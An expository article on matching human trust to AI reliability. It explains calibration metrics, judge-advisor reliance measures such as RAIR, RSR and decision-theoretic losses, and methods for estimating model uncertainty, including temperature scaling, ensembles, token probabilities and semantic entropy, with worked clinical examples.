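# Uncertainty displays and trust frameworks for matching human trust to the reliability of AI outputs

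## What it means for trust to match reliability

People who use AI systems for diagnosis, programming, study or everyday questions must decide whether to accept, check or reject each output. Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of help. An uncertainty display shows how unsure the system is, using a percentage, a chart, a list of candidate answers, a highlighted word or a hedged sentence. A trust framework describes how trust forms among the user, the system, the organisation that runs it and the institutions that oversee that organisation, so that designers can address all of these relationships. The goal of both is for people to trust a system about as far as it is reliable. Engineers who study how people work with machines pursued this goal for autopilots and plant controllers long before chatbots existed.

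Suppose a physician is reading a scan of a breast lump and has to decide whether to order a biopsy. The software beside the image displays "benign, 73% confident". If that percentage is accurate, the lump has a 27% chance of being malignant. She regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so the expected harm is 0.27 × 9 = 2.43 if she sends the patient home and 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 if she orders the biopsy. She should order it, even though the software's answer of "benign" is probably right. With this weighting, she should order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above one in ten.

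A confidence score, meaning a system's stated or computed probability that its output is correct, can be very useful to a clinician, but the scores may run too high or sit near 73% for every scan. She may also not react to the score, and two clinical experiments disagree on this point. In a study of breast cancer care, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), participants reported less trust when the system showed low confidence than when it showed no score, while high scores brought no significant gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians gave mean trust ratings of 6.95 to high-confidence predictions and 6.96 to low-confidence ones.

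### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most research on trust in AI starts from the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine or another person. By this definition, someone who loses nothing when the output is wrong doesn't need to trust it.

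Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of vulnerability itself. Lee and See organised these definitions using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because a researcher who defines trust as behaviour cannot separate it from other influences on how operators use a machine, such as workload and confidence in their own skill.

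Reliance is whether the user accepts, changes or rejects an output. A physician may trust the software and still ignore it because opening it takes longer than reading the scan herself. People also use tools they distrust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students who distrusted chatbots but used them heavily, and who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One student thought AI "terrible at math" but used it because nobody else was available at two in the morning. The study relied on the students' own accounts of their habits, and eight interviews cannot show how common the pattern is.

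Surveys also support this, though less strongly than they seem to. *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* (The Decoder, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 US adults in which 51% used AI tools for research and only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Among software developers, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. But usage figures don't show how often people accept AI outputs, since a developer who distrusts every suggestion and tests each one before keeping it also counts as a user.

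*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies that treat a high acceptance rate for generated code as trust. Some of these studies have co-authors at companies that sell coding assistants. Developers may accept code for other reasons, such as a close deadline. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that when a person and a system happen to agree, the person's acceptance does not reveal whether they relied on the system. Any behavioural measure of trust has to address this problem.

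Trustworthiness is the set of qualities, in a system and in the people who run it, that make trust in the system warranted. Baltes and colleagues borrow two terms from philosophy to describe the different ways trust can fail to match trustworthiness. Trust is well-grounded when it fits what the system can really do, and justified when it rests on good evidence. A physician who trusts a system because of performance reports she doesn't know are forged has justified trust that is not well-grounded. If she knows nothing about the software and happens to trust it to the right degree, her trust is well-grounded but not justified, and it is unlikely to still fit the software after the next update.

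### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right. Lee and See called these "misuse" and "disuse" and gave examples of both from before the age of machine learning. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

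Researchers use the term "over-reliance" differently. Pal and colleagues apply it when a student accepts an output without checking it, whether or not the output is correct. Under the outcome-based definition, accepting a correct answer is not an error, even if the user habitually accepts answers without checking them.

Lowering trust is not a reliable fix for over-reliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions put to language models, cites earlier evidence that lowering trust can lead people to avoid a system altogether, which replaces over-reliance with under-reliance. It also cites an experiment in which task complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on AI systems but not how much they trusted them.

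### Two things called calibration

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this literature. Trust calibration is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Score calibration means that, of all outputs to which the system gives a confidence of *p*, a share *p* is correct.

Trust can match reliability overall and still fail case by case. If a system is right 80% of the time and a user accepts 80 of every 100 outputs at random, her acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but on average she accepts 16 wrong outputs and rejects 16 right ones. That makes 32 errors, compared with 20 if she had accepted everything. Matching the average is therefore of little use unless the user can also tell good outputs from bad. Lee and See described this finer match in terms of resolution, meaning that trust rises and falls with real differences in capability, and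 specificity, meaning that trust applies to particular functions or moments instead of the system as a whole.

For score calibration there is a formal definition. Write *p(x)* for the probability that a system gives in case *x*, and *y* for the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines a predictor as perfectly calibrated if, for every value *v* that it gives,

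$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v\,] = v.$$

When a calibrated predictor gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60% of those days. A decision-maker can act on the numbers as if they were the true probabilities, and her losses will on average match what she would expect from them. A different predictor, working from different information, could give 30% for one of the same days and also be perfectly calibrated, so 60% is not the only right figure for that day. Likewise, the physician's 73% describes the whole group of scans that receive that score, and her patient's scan is one of them.

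Users' trust can be badly calibrated even when a model's confidence score is well calibrated, most obviously when they never see the score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people answers and explanations from three language models, all since superseded, but not the models' internal probabilities. They asked participants to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. These estimates were much less well calibrated than the internal probabilities, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

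### Measuring a score

The usual measure of score calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts *N* outputs into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a system gives twenty answers, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60%. Seven of the first ten are right, and six of the second ten. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so an ECE of 0.10 could equally come from an underconfident system.

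Discrimination is a separate quality: how well the score separates right outputs from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. To compute it, an evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one. If there are *R* right answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_R$ and *W* wrong answers with scores $w_1, \dots, w_W$, then

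$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } r_i > w_j}{R \times W}.$$

Steyvers and colleagues count only the pairs in which the right answer has the strictly higher score, so a tie counts as zero. The more common convention counts a tie as half a point, so uninformative scores come out at 0.5, the same as guessing.

Thirteen of the twenty answers, or 65%, were right. A second system that gave the same twenty answers and attached 65% to each would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help the user decide which answers to check. A third system might attach 60% to each of the thirteen right answers and 40% to each of the seven wrong ones. Its scores would be poorly calibrated, but a user who learned to check every answer marked 40% would catch every mistake.

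| Scores on the same twenty answers | ECE | AUC (ties count half) | Wrong answers found by checking the ten lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten, 60% on ten | 0.10 | 0.55 | 4 of 7 |
| 65% on all twenty | 0 | 0.50 | 3.5 of 7 on average, picking at random |
| 60% on the right ones, 40% on the wrong ones | 0.40 | 1.00 | 7 of 7 |

Medical models can behave like the third system. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) points out that a model can rank patients correctly by risk and still consistently overstate the probability of disease. The paper cites a review that found reports of discrimination for 63% of models but reports of calibration for only 36%. This gap matters to the physician with the breast scan because she needs a true probability to compare costs, and a correct ranking alone doesn't give her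 one.

A low ECE can also be misleading. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes a case in which a predictor that ignores all the evidence and always gives 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while a predictor that always reports the true probability has an ECE of at least one third. This happens because samples are finite. If a score of 0.6 occurs only once, the measured accuracy at that score is either 0 or 1, so even a correct 0.6 looks badly wrong. Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. With ten answers in a bin, a system whose 90% scores are perfectly calibrated will still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

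One remedy is to use the Brier score, which rewards both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that the score splits into a term for calibration and a term for sharpness, meaning how much information the predictions carry. The three systems in the table score 0.245, 0.228 and 0.160. The third system does best despite its ECE. The system with two levels of confidence does worse than the one that always gives 65%, because its small gain in information does not make up for its overconfidence.

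The same split between calibration and resolution applies to people's judgements. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) explains this with a task in which half of the blood cells shown were blast cells. A participant who answered "50%" for every cell would be perfectly calibrated but would score zero out of a possible 0.25 for resolution, which measures how informative the answers are.

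The study by Steyvers and colleagues shows that models' explanations can fail to convey much of the information their internal probabilities contain about whether an answer is right. Those probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations managed 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing.

### Randomness and gaps in learning

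A single percentage also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. Two lumps can look identical on a scan even though only one is malignant, and training a model on more scans of the same kind would not help it tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. For example, the model may have been trained on few scans of very dense breast tissue.

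The physician would like to know whether the scan itself is ambiguous or the model has seen too few patients like hers. In the first case, she needs a different test, such as the biopsy. In the second, she has reason to doubt the 73% itself, and a colleague with experience of such patients may be able to read the same scan well.

A score can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong for a particular group of patients, because calibration is an average. Suppose the software gives a score of 73% to its outputs on 1,000 scans. Of these, 900 come from a familiar group of patients, and the software is right on 675 of them, or 75%. The other 100 come from a group that the training data barely covered, and the software is right on 55 of them. In total, 730 of the 1,000 outputs are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 18 percentage points too high for patients in the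 smaller group.

### From the estimate to the patient

Five steps connect the model's computation to what happens to the patient: estimate, display, interpretation, decision and surroundings. The system has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and the screen has to display that estimate. The physician has to interpret it, and she could easily misread "benign, 73% confident" as a 73% chance of cancer. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) cites several experiments showing that, even without this kind of mistake, people have trouble working out from confidence values when to trust a prediction. The physician then has to decide, considering her own reading of the scan and the consequences of each kind of error.

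Context affects each of these steps. Lee and See described a similar path, from display through belief and trust to reliance, and placed it within an individual, organisational and cultural context. Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that clinicians begin to form their trust well before they see an interface and keep revising it once the system is in use. They cite interviews in which pathologists wanted to know how many cases, and what types, a system had learned from. Some would not trust a system at all unless well-respected clinicians had made the judgements in its training data.

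## How studies measure whether trust is calibrated

Most experiments ask participants to answer each question twice, because agreeing with an AI system does not by itself show reliance on it. Psychologists first used this method to study advice between people, calling the decision-maker the "judge" and the source of advice the "advisor".

In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant studies a case and records an answer without help. The researcher then shows the AI's advice, along with any display or explanation under test, and the participant either keeps or changes the answer. The researcher compares the answers before and after the advice to see whether it changed the decision, and checks them against the correct answer to see whether the change was for the better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 papers, 20 of which use this design.

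Suppose the physician reads 100 scans in this way and answers "benign" or "malignant" each time. Her first answer and the software's advice are both right on 55 scans. Only the software is right on 25, only she is right on 5, and both are wrong on 15. On her own she would get 60 right, and the software 80. A study can compare her final answers when the software shows only its advice with those she gives when it adds an uncertainty display. If she never changes an answer that the software agrees with, only the 30 scans on which they disagree can affect her score.

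| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Only the software was right, and she switched | 20 | 15 |
| Only the software was right, and she kept her answer | 5 | 10 |
| Only she was right, and she kept her answer | 1 | 4 |
| Only she was right, and she switched | 4 | 1 |
| Final answers right, out of 100 | 76 | 74 |

With the display, she gives up a right answer once instead of four times, but she keeps a wrong one ten times instead of five. Her over-reliance falls, but so does her accuracy. In both conditions she would do better by always copying the software, which gives 80 right answers. Choosing the right side in every disagreement would give her 85.

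### Agreement, switching and accuracy

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It falls from 94% to 86% when the physician sees the display. But on 70 of the 100 scans, she and the AI gave the same answer before she saw any advice, so most of this agreement isn't evidence that she relied on the advice.

The switching rate is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, so it leaves out scans where the person and the AI already agreed. Here it falls from 24 in 30 to 16 in 30. It is a better measure of the advice's influence, but it counts a switch from right to wrong the same as a switch from wrong to right.

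Final accuracy measures how good the decisions were, but not how the person reached them. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that a decision aid can raise accuracy merely by making people follow more of the advice. They also warn against judging an aid by reliance alone. In their example, a system is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions, and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations. She agrees with the system 70% of the time whichever three she rejects, but she gets all ten questions right if she rejects the three wrong recommendations and only four if she rejects three of the right ones.

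### Two rates for appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two separate rates that use only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they were wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

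$$\mathrm{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI when only the AI was right}}{\text{all cases in which only the AI was right}}$$

$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\text{own answers kept when only the user was right}}{\text{all cases in which only the user was right}}$$

Without the display, the physician's RAIR is 20/25, or 80%, and her RSR is 1/5, or 20%. With the display, her RAIR is 60% and her RSR is 80%. So the display did help her tell when the software was right. Without it, she switched in 80% of the cases where the software was right and 80% of the cases where it was wrong, so her switching was unrelated to whether the software was right. With the display, she switched in 60% of the cases where the software was right and only 20% of the cases where it was wrong.

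Her accuracy still fell because the two groups differ so much in size. The higher RSR meant three more correct answers out of 5, and the lower RAIR meant five fewer out of 25. A researcher who averaged the two rates would report a rise from 50% to 70% and might conclude that the display had worked. Anyone using these rates therefore needs to report how many cases each is based on.

The rates can also move in opposite directions in real experiments. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case. But people who saw examples had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The sizes of these effects are very uncertain, because the interval for the increase in RAIR ran from 0.3% to 32.9% and the interval for the decrease in RSR ran from 1.0% to 24.6%.

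Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases of initial agreement partly because reliance can't be observed in them. They also see an ethical difference between a physician who gives up a correct diagnosis because of bad advice and one who would have made the mistake anyway. An older measure counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, including both of these cases. By that measure, the physician over-relied in 19 of 20 cases without the display and in 16 of 20 with it. Each total includes 15 scans that she had already misread. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for giving up a right answer, which makes the figures 4 of 5 and 1 of 5. Readers can't compare over-reliance rates from two studies without checking which definition each one used.

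A good display might lead the physician to look again at some of the 15 scans that she and the software both misread, but neither rate would reflect the improvement because both leave out agreements. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes a third approach, the "dominance" view, which counts such cases, but only two of its 22 papers used it.

### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

The physician's results without the display also show why describing reliance as too little or too much can mislead. She did worse than the software alone, which suggests she relied on it too little. But 19 of her 24 errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests she relied on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this contradiction in published experiments and proposes resolving it by separating how often a person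 sides with the AI from how well she chooses when to do so.

Their method compares real participants with an imaginary, perfectly rational decision-maker. In each case she sees the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the case itself, and chooses whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. Guo and colleagues then calculate four scores:

- The baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the better of always following the AI and never following it. In the example it is 80.
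- The benchmark, $R$, is the rational decision-maker's score. With perfect selection it is 85.
- The restricted benchmark, $R^m$, is the best score she could get if she had to side with the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real participant.
- The behavioural score, $B$, is what the participant achieved.

Reliance loss, the loss from relying on the AI at the wrong rate, is the gap between $R$ and $R^m$. Discrimination loss, the loss from failing to tell cases apart, is the gap between $R^m$ and $B$. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by $R - R_\varnothing$, the most anyone could gain by combining the person's answers with the AI's.

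Without the display, the physician sided with the software in 24 of the 30 disagreements. Her best possible score at that rate is 55 + 24 + 5 = 84, which she would get by siding with it in 24 of the 25 cases where it was right and keeping her own answer in the other six, five of which would be correct. With the display, she sided with it 16 times, so her best possible score is 55 + 16 + 5 = 76.

| Right answers out of 100 | Without display | With display |
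|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 85 | 85 |
| Best score at her own switching rate | 84 | 76 |
| Her score | 76 | 74 |
| Reliance loss | 1 | 9 |
| Discrimination loss | 8 | 2 |

Without the display, she sided with the software about as often as she should have, but in the wrong cases. The display nearly fixed her choice of cases but made her too reluctant to switch. This breakdown suggests keeping the display and telling physicians how often the software is right when they disagree with it, although a designer who saw only the drop from 76 to 74 might abandon the display. Guo and colleagues caution that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other too.

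They measure losses in payoffs because some mistakes cost more than others, whereas the table counts all errors equally. If giving up a right answer did more than five-thirds as much harm as rejecting right advice, the display would cause less total harm despite the lower accuracy.

A benchmark of 85 also requires something in the scan or the advice to reveal which answer is right. If the software's errors have no detectable pattern, a rational decision-maker would follow it every time and score 80. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a range for the benchmark. For the upper end, they treat every case as unique, as if the decision-maker could learn whose answer is right in each one. For the lower end, they group similar cases and let her learn only what holds for each group.

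Reanalysing earlier experiments with this breakdown changed some of the conclusions. Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on questions from the US law school admission test, and suspected that explanations brought no improvement because people relied on the advice too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants sided with the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Lai and Tan had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, which made the task a poor test of whether people and AI do better together.

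A third reanalysis suggests that the judge-advisor design, which asks people for an answer before showing them advice, may itself change the behaviour researchers want to measure. In the original study, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the question, and others answered before seeing it. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues avoid the two-step design, partly because people may stick to their first guess and because many real decisions have no separate first answer. For example, a physician whose software marks a scan before she opens it never forms an opinion without the software, so researchers can't calculate Schemmer's rates for her.

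### Why more trust is not better calibration

Researchers also use questionnaires in which people rate how much they trust a system, because behaviour does not reveal attitudes. These ratings predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher trust scores followed more of the AI's advice, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much they followed. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to have lower scores, so someone with a low score may be checking carefully.

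Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether to calibrate trust or reliance. Bauhs and Cooke defined trust calibration in 1994 as the relation between users' reliance and a system's reliability, according to Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, 2024). In the same year, Lee and Moray defined it as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. The choice of definition affects the results. Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The information therefore improved calibration as Lee and Moray defined it, but did little for calibration as Bauhs and Cooke defined it. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the field still has no single definition of appropriate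 trust.

Under either definition, calibration is a match between trust and reliability, and a trust rating measures only trust. A rise in average trust from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale could be an improvement if the system is very reliable, or a danger if it is poor. No point on the scale corresponds to being right 80% of the time, so researchers cannot tell from the rating alone which has happened. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to estimate the probability that each answer was correct, which researchers can compare with how often the answers were correct.

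Some behavioural scores have a similar weakness. They can rise just because people follow more advice, as long as most of the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the study found no sign that explanations affected people differently depending on whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

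### Invented advice, low stakes and single cases

Seven of the 22 papers in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used simulated AI. Simulating the AI lets researchers control when its advice is wrong, but the mix of errors they choose can decide the result. Suppose a researcher balanced the test so that the physician alone was right on 15 scans and the software alone on another 15, instead of 5 and 25. If the physician switched at the same rates as before, her score would rise from 70 without the display to 76 with it. The display would now look like a success, even though its effect on her behaviour had not changed. Invented errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and invented confidence scores may track those errors more closely than any real model's would.

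Twenty of the 22 papers recruited lay people or crowd workers, who usually lose nothing if they are wrong. Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability, so it is doubtful whether such experiments measure trust at all. A participant with nothing at stake may accept the advice to finish sooner, and the researcher would record this as over-reliance. Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to try, but it does not reproduce the physician's problem, in which one kind of error is nine times as bad as the other.

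If each participant sees only one case and the advice happens to be right, someone who accepts everything will look the same as someone who chooses carefully. Even a session of 20 cases, at the proportions in the example, would contain only one in which the participant alone was right, so her RSR could only be 0% or 100%. Researchers can pool participants to estimate an average, but they cannot tell whether a particular person distinguishes good advice from bad. Most studies also look at one-off interactions, which cannot show how people adjust after seeing the system fail.

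Studies of real use avoid invented advice and artificial tasks. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers together with the user's next message. When users replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The researchers counted the rest as acceptance, meaning only that the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer. The records do not include independent browsing, so some of these users may have checked the answer elsewhere. The researchers also did not assess whether the answers were correct, so the acceptance category combines users who accepted right answers with users who accepted wrong ones.

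## How a model's uncertainty is estimated

Systems differ in how they calculate a figure like the "73%" beside the physician's scan. An image classifier computes a probability for each possible diagnosis as it produces its answer. A chatbot computes probabilities for the next piece of text, so researchers have had to devise other ways to score a whole answer.

### Class probabilities and temperature scaling

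A classifier takes a scan as input and computes one raw number, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

During training *T* is 1. If the logits are 2 for "benign" and 0 for "malignant", the formula gives "benign" a probability of 88%. Neural networks are often overconfident after training, so perhaps only 73% of the scans with this score are benign.

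Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number, the temperature *T*. An engineer takes labelled scans that the network did not see in training and finds the value of *T* that minimises the log loss, a penalty that grows as the correct class gets a lower probability. If *T* is 2, the 88% becomes 73%.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, which never changes which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. With two classes, the ranking of scans by confidence doesn't change either. Temperature scaling can therefore correct the calibration of scores but not improve discrimination. It also applies the same correction to every scan. If a network is overconfident about dense breast tissue and underconfident about everything else, the fitted temperature is a compromise that leaves both groups miscalibrated.

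### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Engineers can estimate uncertainty by training an ensemble of several networks on the same data from different random starting points. They run all the networks on the same scan, then output the average of the predicted probabilities and a measure of how much the predictions differ. A single network's output doesn't show whether another network trained on the same data would give a similar result.

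A Bayesian neural network applies the same idea by learning a range of plausible values for each of its weights. The full calculation usually takes too much computation, so engineers approximate it. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, they run one network many times on the same scan, switch off a random selection of its units each time, and use the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.

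Disagreement helps to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The usual method measures uncertainty as entropy, which for two classes is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and zero at certainty. Suppose five networks all give "benign" 73%. The entropy of the average is 0.84 bits, and so is each network's own entropy. The networks agree, so the method attributes all the uncertainty to the scan. If they instead give 99%, 98%, 95%, 50% and 23%, the average is still 73% and its entropy is still 0.84 bits, but the networks' own entropies average only 0.46 bits. The remaining 0.38 bits come from disagreement, which the method counts as epistemic uncertainty. The physician has more reason to ask an experienced colleague in the second case.

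However, networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and their agreement is then falsely reassuring. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) caution in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that practical attempts to separate these two kinds of uncertainty are often unreliable. Ensembles can also perform poorly on medical data. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between several uncertainty estimates and the size of the models' errors. The correlation for ensembles was 0.18 on lung cancer data and −0.26 on colorectal cancer data, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the entropy of the predicted probabilities. This is weak evidence against ensembles in general, because the ensemble results varied greatly between runs, fewer than 3% of the people in each dataset had cancer, and the researchers were testing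 a rival method of their own.

Running several copies of a large language model is very expensive, so most work on chatbots uses other methods.

### Token probabilities

A language model takes the text so far as input and computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is the product of these steps:

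$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores regardless of their content, because each extra token can only lower the product. Engineers often average the logarithms of the probabilities to remove this effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) applies this method to words that the model splits into pieces. If three pieces have probabilities of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.99, converting the average logarithm back to a probability gives 0.71, and the display shows an uncertainty of 0.29 for the word.

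These figures measure uncertainty about the next word, which can be higher or lower than uncertainty about whether a claim is true. A model may divide its probability among several ways of saying the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that could answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Each wording may have a low probability even if the model almost never names another city.

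A model can assign high probabilities to the words of a false claim. Training teaches a model which words tend to follow others, so an error that people often repeat in writing can get a high probability. Each probability also depends on the words already chosen. Once a model has written "Marie Curie was born in Kra", the ending "ków" is nearly certain to follow, although she was born in Warsaw.

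Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the problem of wording. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter is the model's probability for the whole answer, which is why many calibration studies use such questions.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Researchers can get a similar one-token judgement on an open question by giving the model the question and a proposed answer and asking whether the answer is true. They then read off the probability of the token "true". This method, known as P(True), gives the answer one score however the model worded it. It requires token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't supply.

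The typical failure when models rate their own answers is overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) presented identical answers to six open-weight models, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's. P(True), the probability the model assigns to an answer being true, was on average 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by about 0.10 on average, without retraining.

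A simpler method is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any chatbot and takes almost no extra computation. But the model generates "95%" in the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure need not match its token probabilities. Stated percentages also tend to cluster near the top of the scale. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 80% of the model Qwen2.5-32B's answers to trivia questions fell in two confidence bands, centred on 85% and 95%.

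What the percentage measures also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before it works through a problem, which estimates whether it can solve the problem, from its confidence afterwards, which estimates whether the answer it gave is right.

### Sampling answers and comparing their meaning

Another approach is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see how often the answers agree. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and, for most kinds of question, used a second language model to group those with the same meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the confidence score. Semantic entropy summarises all the groups in one number, where $q_g$ is the share of answers in group *g*:

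$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_g q_g \log_2 q_g$$

It is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers spread across more meanings.

Semantic entropy can recognize differently worded answers that mean the same thing, and it needs no access to token probabilities, but the system has to generate dozens of answers to score one. The model that groups the answers by meaning may also make mistakes. A more basic problem is that semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same false answer every time.

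### One question, three scores

Suppose someone asks a small language model for the capital of Australia and it replies "It's Sydney". The correct answer is Canberra. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The model assigned a probability of 0.30 to opening its answer with "It's" and 0.60 to "Sydney" coming next. When asked how confident it was, it wrote "95%". The researcher asked the original question ten more times, and seven answers named Sydney in various wordings, two named Canberra and one named Melbourne.

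| Method | Calculation | Score for "It's Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.30 × 0.60 | 18% |
| Stated percentage | The number the model wrote | 95% |
| Sampling | 7 of 10 answers named Sydney | 70% |

The token score is low mainly because the model could have worded the same claim in other ways. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities would raise it to 42%. The semantic entropy of the ten answers is 1.16 bits, compared with 3.32 if all ten had differed in meaning. Someone who checks every answer that scores below 80% would catch the mistake using two of the methods but miss it using the stated percentage.

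Researchers have to compare scores with outcomes over many questions to tell which method is best calibrated. This example isn't enough, because even when a method is perfectly calibrated, 30% of the answers it scores at 70% are wrong.

### How well calibrated recent language models are

Early in 2025, the confidence percentages that models stated were very poor guides to whether their answers to hard questions were correct. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert-level academic knowledge, asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and the models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Most had calibration errors above 70%, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A February 2026 table, credited to Scale AI in a copy of Wikipedia's article on the test, lists calibration errors of 46% to 50% for the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

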